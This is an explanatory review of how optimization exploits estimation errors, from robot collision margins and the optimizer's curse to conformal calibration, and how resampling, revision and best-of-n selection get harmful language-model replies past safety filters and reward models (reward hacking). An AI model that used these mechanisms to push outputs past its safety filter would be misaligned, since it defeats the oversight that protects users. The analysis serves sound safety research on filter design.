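Each scenario had only five runs, and margin errors won't always make the planner cautious. The network with partial training data happened to predict danger in places its training data didn't cover. If it had predicted safety there, the planner could have sent the robot through the disk.

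### Enlarging obstacles in advance

An optimizer tends to move to whatever boundary it is given, so engineers often enlarge the obstacles or tighten the limits before planning starts. The planner still follows a boundary, but one far enough from the real one that small errors don't cause a collision. According to *Exact and Bounded Collision Probability for Motion Planning under Gaussian Uncertainty* (2021), planners that do this most often enlarge the robot and the obstacles by three standard deviations of the position error. In a hardware test in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the barrier value briefly fell below zero, but the robot touched nothing because the modeled boundary was some distance from the physical obstacles.

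Momentum is another reason to act early. A body moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it can be unable to avoid an obstacle it has not yet reached. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues started a body 1.6 units from the disk, with a maximum deceleration of 1.2. At a speed of 1.4, it needed 0.82 units to stop and passed the disk with a clearance of 0.14. At a speed of 2, it needed 1.67 units and hit the disk.

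A wider gap sometimes only lengthens the route, as with the extra 11 centimeters around the pillar. In tight spaces, it can make the task impossible. A robot 40 centimeters wide has 10 centimeters to spare on each side of a 60-centimeter doorway. With a σ of 5 centimeters, the 8-centimeter gap for a 5% risk fits, but the 12-centimeter gap for a 1% risk doesn't, so the planner finds no route. *Probabilistic Collision Constraint for Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2021) criticizes methods that overestimate collision risk because they produce worse paths or reject feasible plans.

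The gap must be much wider if engineers don't assume that errors are Gaussian. Amani and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known standard deviation σ and gives a gap of σ√((1 − p)/p) for a risk of at most p. The gap is 4.4σ for a 5% risk and 9.9σ for a 1% risk, which is half a meter on each side for the robot at the doorway.

Mootz and Akhavian also tested a filter that expands every obstacle when a microphone picks up a jackhammer while the robot is moving. If the robot is already close to an obstacle, the expansion can suddenly put it inside the unsafe set, where the formal guarantee no longer covers it. None of their runs broke the limit, but with circular barriers only 5 of 15 reached the end of the course.

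Engineers could instead leave the obstacles as they are and penalize closeness to them. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tried this on a course where the direct lane to the goal ran through the disk. At six penalty weights from 0.05 to 2, the robot entered the disk in all 20 runs. At a weight of 5, it mostly avoided the disk but reached the goal in only 2 runs. The penalty depended on average distance along the path, so it had the same weakness as a limit on average cost.

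A buffer also has to match the errors that actually occur. In the experiment with the wrong speed, the robot's clearance was 0.94 units less than with exact information, so a buffer sized for small sensor errors could have been far too narrow.

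## Why filters err more on the outputs an optimizer picks

Engineers usually size a safety buffer by measuring a filter's errors on typical cases. But an optimizer returns the case that looks best, and a case can look best because it is good or because an estimate of it is wrong. The filter's errors on the returned cases therefore tend to be larger than its errors on typical ones, and they tend to make a case look safer than it is.

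### The optimizer's curse

The decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. In their simplest example, an analyst compares three options that are all truly worth zero. Each option's estimate has a random error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated. The shortfall grows with the number of options, averaging 1.54 for 10 options, 2.51 for 100, and 3.24 for 1,000.

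The shortfall is smaller when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated its size in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* after a consultant pointed out an error in their simulation. When the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average (the original paper reported 0.22). When they are three standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time, and the average shortfall is 0.07.

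*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the bias always has the same sign. Suppose someone picks the decision with the lowest estimated cost. Its estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the truly best decision, and the estimate for the truly best decision is right on average. So the chosen decision's estimated cost is, on average, no higher than the lowest true cost, while its actual cost is at least that high. The paper relates this to overfitting, in which a model does better on the data it was fitted to than on new data.

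Uneven uncertainty makes the curse worse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, but their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about 90% of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, coined *Goodhart's curse* for the combination of the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law. If U is a proxy for what people value, V, then a strong search for high U tends to find places where U is higher than V. The errors can come from flaws in the proxy's definition as well as noise in measuring it. To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler proposed starting from a prior expectation about the options and distrusting estimates far above it, especially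 uncertain ones. According to Arbital, this works only if the prior and the stated uncertainties are correct, because a wide search will also find the errors in those.

Goodhart's curse doesn't always make selection a bad idea. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample in which the proxy and the goal are jointly Gaussian and positively correlated. The option with the highest proxy value will probably be worse than that value suggests, but it is still the best choice available. Arbital concedes that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

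That reassurance is weaker when the estimate decides whether an option is safe. Although an option worth less than expected may still be the best one, an output riskier than expected may be one that nobody should have received.

### Errors that decide what passes

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, apply the curse to limits by considering a planner who must choose a course of medical treatment or machine maintenance within a budget. Even if the cost estimate for every plan is right on average, a plan is more likely to pass the budget check when its estimate is too low. The plans that pass therefore cost more than their estimates on average, and some exceed the budget.

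A safety filter has the same problem, and the generator's objective can make it much worse. Suppose a search covers 1,000 possible replies, of which 900 have a true harm of 0.3 and 100 have a true harm of 0.7. A reply is harmful if its true harm is at least 0.5, which is also the filter's threshold. The filter's errors are independent and Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A harmful reply passes only if the filter underestimates its harm by at least 0.2, which happens 2.3% of the time. About 880 safe replies and 2 harmful ones pass, so a reply chosen at random from those that pass has a 0.26% chance of being harmful.

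Now suppose the objective rates the harmful replies highest. The optimizer returns a harmful reply whenever at least one of the 100 passes, which has a 90% chance of happening. The filter hasn't changed, and its errors still average zero. If the objective instead rated the safe replies highest, the optimizer would almost never return a harmful one.

This 90% is the *selected risk*, the probability that the output an optimizer returns is truly unsafe. It depends on the filter, the objective and the search, so testing the filter alone cannot determine it.

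### Exact coverage with any failure rate

Thind and colleagues prove a strong version of this claim for filters with a statistical guarantee. The guarantee comes from *conformal prediction*, a method for choosing a margin that the engineer adds to every filter score before comparing it with the threshold. To choose the margin, the engineer samples random points, measures how far the filter underestimates the true value at each one, and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With 99 points and a target of 90%, the margin is the 90th error in the list.

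A point is *covered* if its padded score is at least as high as its true value. A new random point is then covered with 90% probability, however poor the filter is. This requires only that the new point be interchangeable with the sample, as it is when both come from the same random process.

Thind and colleagues' counterexample uses a square of points with coordinates u and v, each between 0 and 1. A point is truly safe if u + v ≤ 1. The filter's estimate leaves out u, so without a margin it passes every point in the square. Its error at each point is u. For random points, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a 90% margin is about 0.9. With that margin, the filter passes only points with v ≤ 0.1.

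Every objective in the example rewards a high v, so the optimizer always returns a point with v = 0.1. If the objective also favors a low u, the optimizer returns (0, 0.1), which is safe because the coordinates add up to 0.1. If it favors a high u, the optimizer returns (1, 0.1), which is unsafe because they add up to 1.1. The selected risk therefore equals the share of objectives that favor a high u, so it is 30% if 30% of them do. It can be anything from 0% to 100%, even though coverage of random points remains exactly what the engineer asked for and only 5% of the random points that pass are unsafe.

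A stricter target doesn't change how often the optimizer fails. At 99% coverage, the filter passes only points with v ≤ 0.01, but (1, 0.01) is still unsafe. The violation does shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, so the stricter target would help if small violations did little damage.

The result also holds when the filter doesn't always err on the lenient side. Thind and colleagues replace the lenient filter with the least-squares fit that uses v alone, whose errors average zero. The 90% margin falls to about 0.4, the filter again passes points with v ≤ 0.1, and the same objectives lead to the same failures.

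*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) presents an earlier method with a stronger guarantee, that the optimizer's own solution is safe with the chosen probability. The guarantee depends on what the paper calls a mild assumption of conditional independence. As Thind and colleagues explain it, once a point's true safety is given, whether the point passes must be independent of whether the margin covers it. This is hard to satisfy because an unsafe point can pass only if its error is larger than the margin, so the margin covers none of the unsafe points that pass.

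### Why reweighting the data can't help

Statisticians have a standard correction for calibration data that come from the wrong distribution, which is to reweight them. If long replies make up 30% of what a system returns but only 10% of the calibration data, the engineer can count each long reply three times when computing the margin. This method requires calibration data that cover every kind of output the system returns.

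In the square, every returned point has a v exactly equal to the cutoff. A random point can come very close to the line v = cutoff, but its chance of landing exactly on it is zero. The calibration sample therefore contains no points on the line, and no reweighting can make it represent the returned points.

The same is true whenever the filter's limit is active, because the optimizer then returns points on the surface where the padded score equals the threshold, and random calibration data have zero probability of landing there. Thind and colleagues show that this almost never fails, even for a filter that gives the same score to a whole region, where random points could land on the surface. Such a filter has at most countably many scores that random points hit with positive probability, and a margin that comes from continuously varying errors has zero probability of matching one of them.

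Even if the limit is active for only some objectives, some of the decisions the optimizer returns still lie on a surface that contains none of the data. In one of the paper's experiments, the limit was active for 64% of returned decisions in a reactor and 70% in a chemical plant.

The proof assumes that scores vary continuously and that the optimizer lands exactly on the limit. A language model that samples replies usually stops short of the limit, so suitable weights could exist. They would still be hard to estimate if the optimizer's replies are rare in the calibration data.

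### A reactor, a chemical plant and a water network

Thind and colleagues then tested the effect on three simulated systems. For each, they trained a filter to predict whether a design meets a requirement, ran an optimizer constrained by the filter with 200 objectives in each of five runs, and checked every returned design in the simulator.

| System | Requirement | Unsafe designs, no margin | Unsafe designs, 90% margin |
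|---|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | Minimum benzene output | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto chemical plant | Minimum product flow | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | Minimum pressure at every junction | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin made almost no difference even though it covered 89% to 94% of random designs, which rules out faulty calibration as the cause. General leniency isn't the cause either, because Thind and colleagues trained these filters to overestimate the risk at most training points. Low overall accuracy also doesn't explain the failures. The water network's filter explained more than 99% of the variation in its training data, compared with 76% to 90% for the other two, but half of its returned designs still failed.

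Margins can still help, despite the result of this comparison. The calibration added little because these filters were already conservative. In six of the 15 runs, designs failed slightly more often with the margin than without it, but in two of those six the margin was negative, which loosened the filter. Larger constant margins reduced failures, to between 20% and 26% at the greatest sacrifice tested.

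The choice of objectives may also have raised the failure rates. Except in the coverage test described next, Thind and colleagues drew objectives from five families, two of which steer the optimizer toward points where the filter errs badly.

The coverage test used plain random objectives on the reactor and the chemical plant. It compared two kinds of filter, a formula and a neural network. Some margins were constant, and others, taken from the earlier conformal method, widened where the filter seemed less accurate. There were six combinations, with five runs each. In every run, Thind and colleagues measured coverage at three kinds of points:

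- random designs that the filter had not seen
- designs that the optimizer returned
- random designs that were as close to the boundary as the returned ones

A design exactly on the boundary is safe if and only if it is covered. Coverage of random designs was between 89.5% and 99% in all 30 runs, but coverage of returned designs was below 90% in 26 of them and fell as low as 17%.

The third group, designs that happened to lie near the filter's boundary, tests whether the filter is bad everywhere in that region. If it were, these designs would do as badly as those the optimizer chose. In almost every run they did better, by 12 to 70 percentage points. Closeness to the boundary therefore can't explain the whole loss, and the most likely cause is that the objective steers the optimizer to particular parts of the boundary. This also suggests that collecting more random data from a thin band around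 the boundary isn't enough to fix the problem.

The exception was the reactor's formula filter with a margin that widened where the filter seemed less accurate. That margin covered at least 94% of returned designs in four of five runs and 80% in the other. The same kind of margin failed in all five runs with the neural network. An estimate of where the filter errs can therefore protect the returned designs, but only if the estimate is good at the points the optimizer reaches.

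In another version of the test, Thind and colleagues added a penalty that pulled the optimizer toward a fixed point well inside the safe region. As the penalty grew, coverage of the returned designs rose, reaching 100% in 28 of 30 runs. The filter, margin and solver stayed the same throughout, so they could not have lowered coverage on their own, without the pull toward the boundary. The strongest penalties are less informative because they bring all the designs close to a single point, where coverage mostly reflects the filter's local error.

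They also asked whether stricter calibration would solve the problem. The table gives coverage for the reactor with a constant margin, as a range where the five runs differed.

| Target coverage | Formula, random designs | Formula, returned designs | Network, random designs | Network, returned designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 50–68% | 90.5–96% | 15–51% |
| 90% | 91% | 53–71% | 95.5–99% | 19–60% |
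| 98% | 96.5% | 63–80% | 98.5–100% | 46–84% |
| 99% | 99% | 100% | 98.5–100% | 76–96% |

With the formula, the returned designs were fully covered at a target of 99%, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse than at 90%. The network still fell short at 99%. Someone who looked only at random designs could not have told which target was strict enough. Thind and colleagues propose calibrating on the decisions the optimizer returns.

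These systems have five to eight design variables and use a solver that pushes hard against its limits. The tests show that the failure happens in realistic engineering models, but the effect may be much larger or smaller for a text classifier.

### When random errors did no damage

Kim and Jang found a case in which the limit remained effective despite selection. They simulated patients with sepsis and had a decision rule choose among 21 treatment strategies under a limit on the number of treatments. A simple rule picked the strategy with the best estimated survival among those whose estimated average number of treatments was within the limit. A stricter rule required the estimated probability of exceeding the limit to be at most 20%.

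They then added random errors that averaged zero to the estimates and counted how often the chosen strategy's true average cost was over budget. This happened in 6.8% to 12.8% of cases with the simple rule, but never with the stricter rule, even with errors of 30%.

The stricter rule succeeded because it kept a reserve, so a strategy that averaged too many treatments could pass only if random errors were very large. At a budget of 12 treatments, the strategy it chose went over budget for 12.6% of patients, compared with 42.7% for the simple rule's choice. But the reserve also reduced survival to 14 to 18 percentage points below that of the best strategy whose average fit the budget, whereas the simple rule lost at most 4 points.

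The count of zero also depends on defining a violation by average cost. The stricter rule limits the probability of an overrun. Across four simulated settings, that probability was within the stated tolerance on average but exceeded it in up to 47.9% of individual choices. Almost all of these excesses were within the sampling error that Kim and Jang's theorem allows.

Two results for the simple rule fit the optimizer's curse. It went over budget in 4.6% of cases when it chose among seven strategies and in 8.0% when it chose among 21. Errors in the cost estimates alone raised its overruns from 12.8% to 14.0%, while errors in the survival estimates alone cut them to 6.3%, evidently because noise in the objective made the rule less likely to choose strategies near the budget.

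The stricter rule did fail when the errors were all in one direction and large enough. Kim and Jang lowered all the cost estimates by the same percentage, since a model trained on past treatment records can underestimate cost when sicker patients received more treatment. The rule never went over budget when the estimates were 10% too low, but it did in 0.7% of cases when they were 30% too low, 9.2% at 40% and 33.1% at 50%.

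Uneven errors were more damaging than their average suggested. In a setting based on records from intensive-care patients, a regression model underestimated cost by only 5.3% on average, but its estimates ranged from 28% too low on four neighboring strategies to 79% too high on another. The stricter rule then chose a strategy whose average cost was too high in 11.7% to 15.0% of cases. In the same setting, a uniform underestimate of 30% had led to such choices in only 6.6% of cases. The average error is a poor measure of the risk because an optimizer can settle on the few options whose costs are underestimated.

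A reserve therefore protects against errors much smaller than the reserve, even after selection. For a safety filter, the errors that matter are those on the harmful outputs the objective favors most, and a low average error is weak evidence that these are small.

### Accurate models that still mislead

The original optimizer's curse comes from random noise, and fresh data can expose it. If an analyst picks an option with one dataset and re-estimates its value with another, the second estimate is unbiased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this check can fail when the model's errors are systematic. The winner's curse is the older name for the effect in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the item's value.

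In their first example, a treatment's benefit rises steadily with the dose until the dose reaches 99% of the maximum, then drops to zero at the maximum. (The 99% figure is adjustable.) An analyst with unlimited data from random doses fits a straight line through zero. The line's typical error is about 6% of the highest benefit, so it looks accurate. But the line is highest at the maximum dose, where it predicts 99.5% of the highest benefit and the true benefit is zero.

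A second dataset would produce the same line and the same false prediction. The error comes from fitting a straight line, and it barely affects average accuracy because it is confined to 1% of the doses. A safety filter can have the same flaw in reverse if it rates a narrow class of harmful outputs as safe and the generator's objective happens to favor that class.

Choosing a more flexible model doesn't necessarily help. In the second example, people can go to location A or B, and their outcome depends on a personal trait but not on the location. Almost everyone in the data went to B, so the data can't distinguish a trait that matters everywhere from one that matters only at B. The analyst's ridge regression, which favors small coefficients, splits the effect equally between the two explanations.

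The model's predictions for B are right, but at A it predicts only half the trait's real effect. A therefore looks better than B for people whose trait lowers their outcome, and the optimizer sends them to A for a gain that doesn't exist. The regression could have chosen the correct model. It makes nearly the same mistake on separate datasets because it divides the effect the same way each time.

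Bastani and colleagues also tested a realistic case, assigning refugees to 43 locations to raise employment. They built a simulation in which no assignment could improve the overall employment rate, trained models on 33,000 past cases, and used the models to assign 1,000 new arrivals. When they used the same models to evaluate these assignments, the predicted gains were around 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published studies of real refugees. The published gains may be real, but this kind of evaluation would have shown gains even if they weren't.

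Retraining the models on resampled data left the false gain in place for one of the three model types, reduced it for another and mostly removed it for the third. The third type still had large errors in other versions of the simulation. A method that used only observed outcomes gave estimates that were right on average but varied too much to settle the question.

Bastani and colleagues call this the "medium data" regime. There is enough data to train a model that looks accurate and stable, but too little to check the rare cases that an optimizer selects. They found that the risky practice of evaluating optimized decisions with a model is common. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that optimized decisions with an estimated model, 53 relied on a model to evaluate the result, and 35 of those 53 used the same model for both steps.

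This reasoning about estimates of benefit also applies to estimates of harm. A developer may have enough labeled replies to show that a classifier is accurate overall but very few labels for the kind of reply an optimizer would return. A second classifier trained on a fresh sample of the same kind of data could agree with the first and be wrong in the same places.

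## Choosing or revising outputs until one passes, without training

Even if nobody trains the generator, a system can exploit its filter's errors by drafting several replies to the same prompt or rewriting a reply that the filter blocked. Developers use three procedures of this kind:

- **Resampling:** the system draws drafts one at a time and delivers the first that passes.
- **Best-of-n behind a filter:** the system draws n drafts, discards those the filter blocks, and delivers the most useful of the rest.
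- **Revision:** the generator rewrites a blocked draft in light of the filter's reply and submits it again.

Suppose 10% of drafts are harmful, and the filter misses 5% of those and passes every harmless draft. Then 90% of drafts are harmless, and 0.5% are harmful but pass. Resampling until a draft passes returns a random passing draft, so the output is harmful with probability 0.005/0.905, or about 0.55%.

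Best-of-n can do much worse with the same filter. If harmful drafts always look most useful, the system delivers a harmful draft whenever at least one of the n drafts is harmful and passes the filter. The probability of this is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. If harmful drafts always look least useful, extra drafts reduce the risk, from 0.5% with one draft to 0.1% with two.

Resampling can also be dangerous if harmful drafts are concentrated on certain prompts. When a prompt yields only harmful drafts, each retry is another chance for one to pass the filter, and the probability that one passes within n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The last column of the table assumes that one prompt in ten yields only harmful drafts and the rest yield only harmless ones.

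| Drafts allowed | Resampling, all prompts alike | Best-of-n, harmful drafts look most useful | Resampling, prompt with only harmful drafts | Resampling, one such prompt in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 0.55% | 7.7% | 56% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.55% | 39% | 99.4% | 9.9% |

The figures assume that the filter's errors on different drafts are independent. If the filter instead missed every harmful draft on one harmful topic in twenty and caught every one on the others, retries would make no difference. When a prompt produced only harmful drafts, one would pass the filter 5% of the time, whatever the value of n. Real filters probably fall between these two cases.

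### Retrying until the tests pass

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured resampling on programming tasks, where unit tests act as the filter. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result. Language models wrote solutions to two standard sets of tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The researchers then ran the solutions that passed the original tests through a much larger hidden set of tests, used as a proxy for correctness. A false positive is a solution that passes the original tests but fails the hidden ones. One example was a program that was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

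Retrying doesn't make a passing solution more likely to be correct. The share of passing solutions that are correct therefore limits accuracy, however many attempts a model makes. This limit was lower for weaker models because more of their passing solutions were wrong. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not have matched GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

The false-positive rate also rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was sampled independently. Stroebl and colleagues attribute this to differences in task difficulty. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a passing solution was more likely to be wrong. The last column of the table above shows the same effect. The rate rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers found no explanation for the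 difference.

The researchers then asked when a system should stop trying. A correct solution earned 1 point, no solution earned 0, and the penalty for a false positive ranged from 0 to 8 points. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones write far better code, so the best limits would probably be different today. The argument for a ceiling still applies to any filter that sometimes passes a bad output. With a safety filter, it may also be worth treating a block as information about the prompt. In the example where one prompt in ten is harmful, the filter never blocks a draft for a harmless prompt, so a system that stopped after the first block would keep the risk at 0.5% without refusing anyone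 who could have received a harmless reply.

### When the harmful draft ranks first

Wachi and colleagues prove that when harmful drafts always rank first, best-of-n can get a harmful draft past a filter with an arbitrarily low error rate. In the worked example, the probability of delivering a harmful draft reaches 90% at about 460 drafts.

Harmful drafts needn't look better on average for this to happen. Choose any usefulness score, and let a be the probability that a draft is safe, passes and beats that score. Let b be the same probability for a harmful draft. Best-of-n is certain to deliver harm if at least one harmful draft that passes beats the score and no safe one does, which has probability

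(1 − a)ⁿ − (1 − a − b)ⁿ.

If no safe draft can beat the score (a = 0) and 1% of drafts are harmful and beat it (b = 0.01), the risk is at least 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. With large n, the risk depends on whether safe or harmful drafts produce the most extreme scores.

A simulation by Wachi and colleagues shows how strong this effect can be. In the simulation, 39% of drafts were safe and passed the filter, 1% were harmful and passed, and the filter blocked the rest. Safe drafts had a true value of 0.8 and harmful ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on safe drafts and 1.0 on harmful ones. The harmful share of delivered drafts rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192. When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on both groups, the harmful share fell to zero by n = 32.

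They also tested real models on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. A small Qwen model wrote 256 replies to each prompt. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, blocked any reply whose estimated risk was above 0.05. Beaver, the helpfulness reward model from the Safe RLHF project, ranked the rest. A separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark served as a proxy for true harm.

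| Filter and reward model | Harmful share of delivered replies, n = 1 | n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A harmful reply can be selected because no safe reply passed the filter or because it outranked the safe ones that did. With Llama Guard as the filter and Beaver as the reward model, the first cause accounted for the whole 9.1% harmful rate at n = 1, since a single draft has no competitors. At n = 256, it accounted for only 1.6 percentage points, and harmful replies that outranked safe ones accounted for the other 11.7. Replacing Beaver with Skywork cut the 11.7 points to 5.3. The drafts and the filter's decisions were the same, so this drop came entirely from how the reward model ranked the drafts.

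The increase with Beaver was real but far below the worst case. If harmful replies had been spread evenly across prompts and had always ranked first, choosing among 16 passing drafts would have raised the rate from 9.1% to 78%. Beaver evidently didn't always rank them highest, and they were probably concentrated on some of the prompts. These rates are for harmful requests, not ordinary traffic, and they depend on the HarmBench classifier, which makes mistakes.

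### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Researchers usually measure the strength of this kind of optimization by *KL divergence*, which compares the outputs a procedure returns with those the base model would produce on its own. For each returned output, they take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the procedure and its probability under the base model, and then average over returned outputs. For best-of-n, the literature long used the formula

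log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.8 at n = 16, 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound on the divergence, not the exact value. For example, if a model has only two possible outputs, each with a probability of one half, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws, as with long replies.

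A small divergence can still allow a large risk. In the worked example, best-of-100 raises the share of harmful drafts that get through from 0.5% to 39%, and a shift that large requires a divergence of only about 1.5.

The classic measurements of what happens as divergence grows come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller proxy models learned from 90% of those labels. Gao and colleagues then optimized replies against a proxy and checked them with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed

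R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back at its starting level at d = α/β, which is four times the divergence of the peak. A proxy whose peak came at a divergence of 2, or about 19 drafts, would therefore lose its whole benefit at a divergence of 8, or about 8,100 drafts. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

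Larger proxies and more training data raised the gold score that optimization could reach. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) worked out how the peak gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In theory, the peak grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and the KL divergence. They tested this with proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 replies per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Log M itself explained 99.0%, so the experiment doesn't settle the exact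 form for that proxy.

In either form, the returns to data diminish quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M) raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The theory also implies that the number of drafts beyond which extra drafts stop helping grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. These results apply to average quality, which can keep improving while a rare kind of harmful reply becomes more common.

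### When more drafts must eventually hurt

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study when the decline is unavoidable. They replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's replies, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The percentile of the reply that best-of-n returns then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near u = 1 as n grows.

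Suppose a reply whose proxy score is at percentile u, written as a fraction, has a true quality of u − u⁹. Quality then rises with the proxy score up to the 76th percentile and falls to zero at the top. If the system returns the highest-scoring of n independent drafts, the average quality of the returned reply is 8n/((n + 1)(n + 9)). This average is 0.40 for one draft, peaks at 0.50 for three, and falls to 0.30 for 16 and 0.07 for 100.

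The example also shows that raising n must eventually reduce quality if the replies at the extreme top of the proxy's ranking are worse, on average, than those returned at some smaller n. With enough drafts, best-of-n returns those top-ranked replies. This eventual decline doesn't happen if the proxy's top-ranked replies are the best ones, however inaccurately it ranks the rest.

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem is that as optimization increases, average true quality either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. Quality can therefore improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline steadily. If harm is the only concern, quality declines steadily in the worked example where harmful drafts rank first, so the safest n is 1.

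The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy score and between the 99.9th and 99.95th, and zero everywhere else. Average quality under best-of-n is then 11% at n = 2, 0.8% at n = 13, 24% at n = 1,000 and 0.7% at n = 10,000, so it has two peaks. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion holds if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy percentile rises. This reasonably describes many proxies, but a filter with several separate gaps could violate it.

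Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n with two alternatives. One of them, *soft best-of-n*, picks one of the n drafts at random, with probability proportional to e^(λr), where r is the draft's proxy score. At λ = 0 all drafts are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Both n and λ have to be tuned.

Their own method, *Best-of-Poisson*, has only one parameter, μ. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with that many drafts. The proxy-score percentile u of the returned draft has density (μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)). In theory, the best trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence comes from reweighting every possible reply by e^(λr), where r is its proxy score, but this is impractical because it requires a sum over all possible replies. At the same average proxy score, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is at most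 0.007 higher than this optimum. This makes it an efficient way to raise the proxy score, but it doesn't protect against errors in the proxy. In their experiments, its true reward also rose and then fell.

The defense is *HedgeTune*, a procedure that chooses how hard to optimize. It works in three steps:

1. Collect a sample of replies with both proxy scores and true scores, for example from a judge that is too expensive to use on every reply.
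2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
3. Solve for the value of n, λ or μ at which a small increase would no longer change the average true score.

For best-of-n, the equation in the last step is

∫ q(u)(1 + n ln u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

where q(u) is the true quality at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. With q(u) = u − u⁹, the solution is n = 3, as above.

In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 replies to one summarization prompt. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except among the top replies, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about 50 drafts onward. The team then trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and used them to rank 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. Tuning λ found the peak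 when true reward rose and then fell, but when a proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

HedgeTune needs true scores for the harmful replies that pass the filter, and such replies can be very rare. In the worked example, a random sample of 200 drafts has a 37% chance of containing no harmful draft that passes. The sample would then show no evidence of danger, and HedgeTune could recommend a large n.

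### Penalizing unfamiliar replies

A system can also keep n large and change how it selects a reply. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that best-of-n can degrade once n passes a critical size, even if the reward model's average squared error on the base model's replies is small. They proposed a selection method that limits how far the distribution of returned replies can move from the base model's, and proved that its performance doesn't degrade as n grows.

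Wachi and colleagues apply the same idea to the replies that pass a filter. With Beaver as the reward model, this kept the share of harmful replies closer to what a random choice among passing replies would give. Skywork ranked safe replies higher, and the method limited that benefit too, so it returned harmful replies in 8.7% of cases, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-n.

Yu, Wu and Block argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) that limits on the whole distribution are too conservative because they penalize good unusual replies along with bad ones. Their method, *caution*, lowers each reply's score according to how unfamiliar it looks. A small network is trained to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary replies from the generator. This training requires prompts but no labels. The network's prediction error tends to be larger on replies unlike those in its training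 data. The system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward and picks the reply with the highest result.

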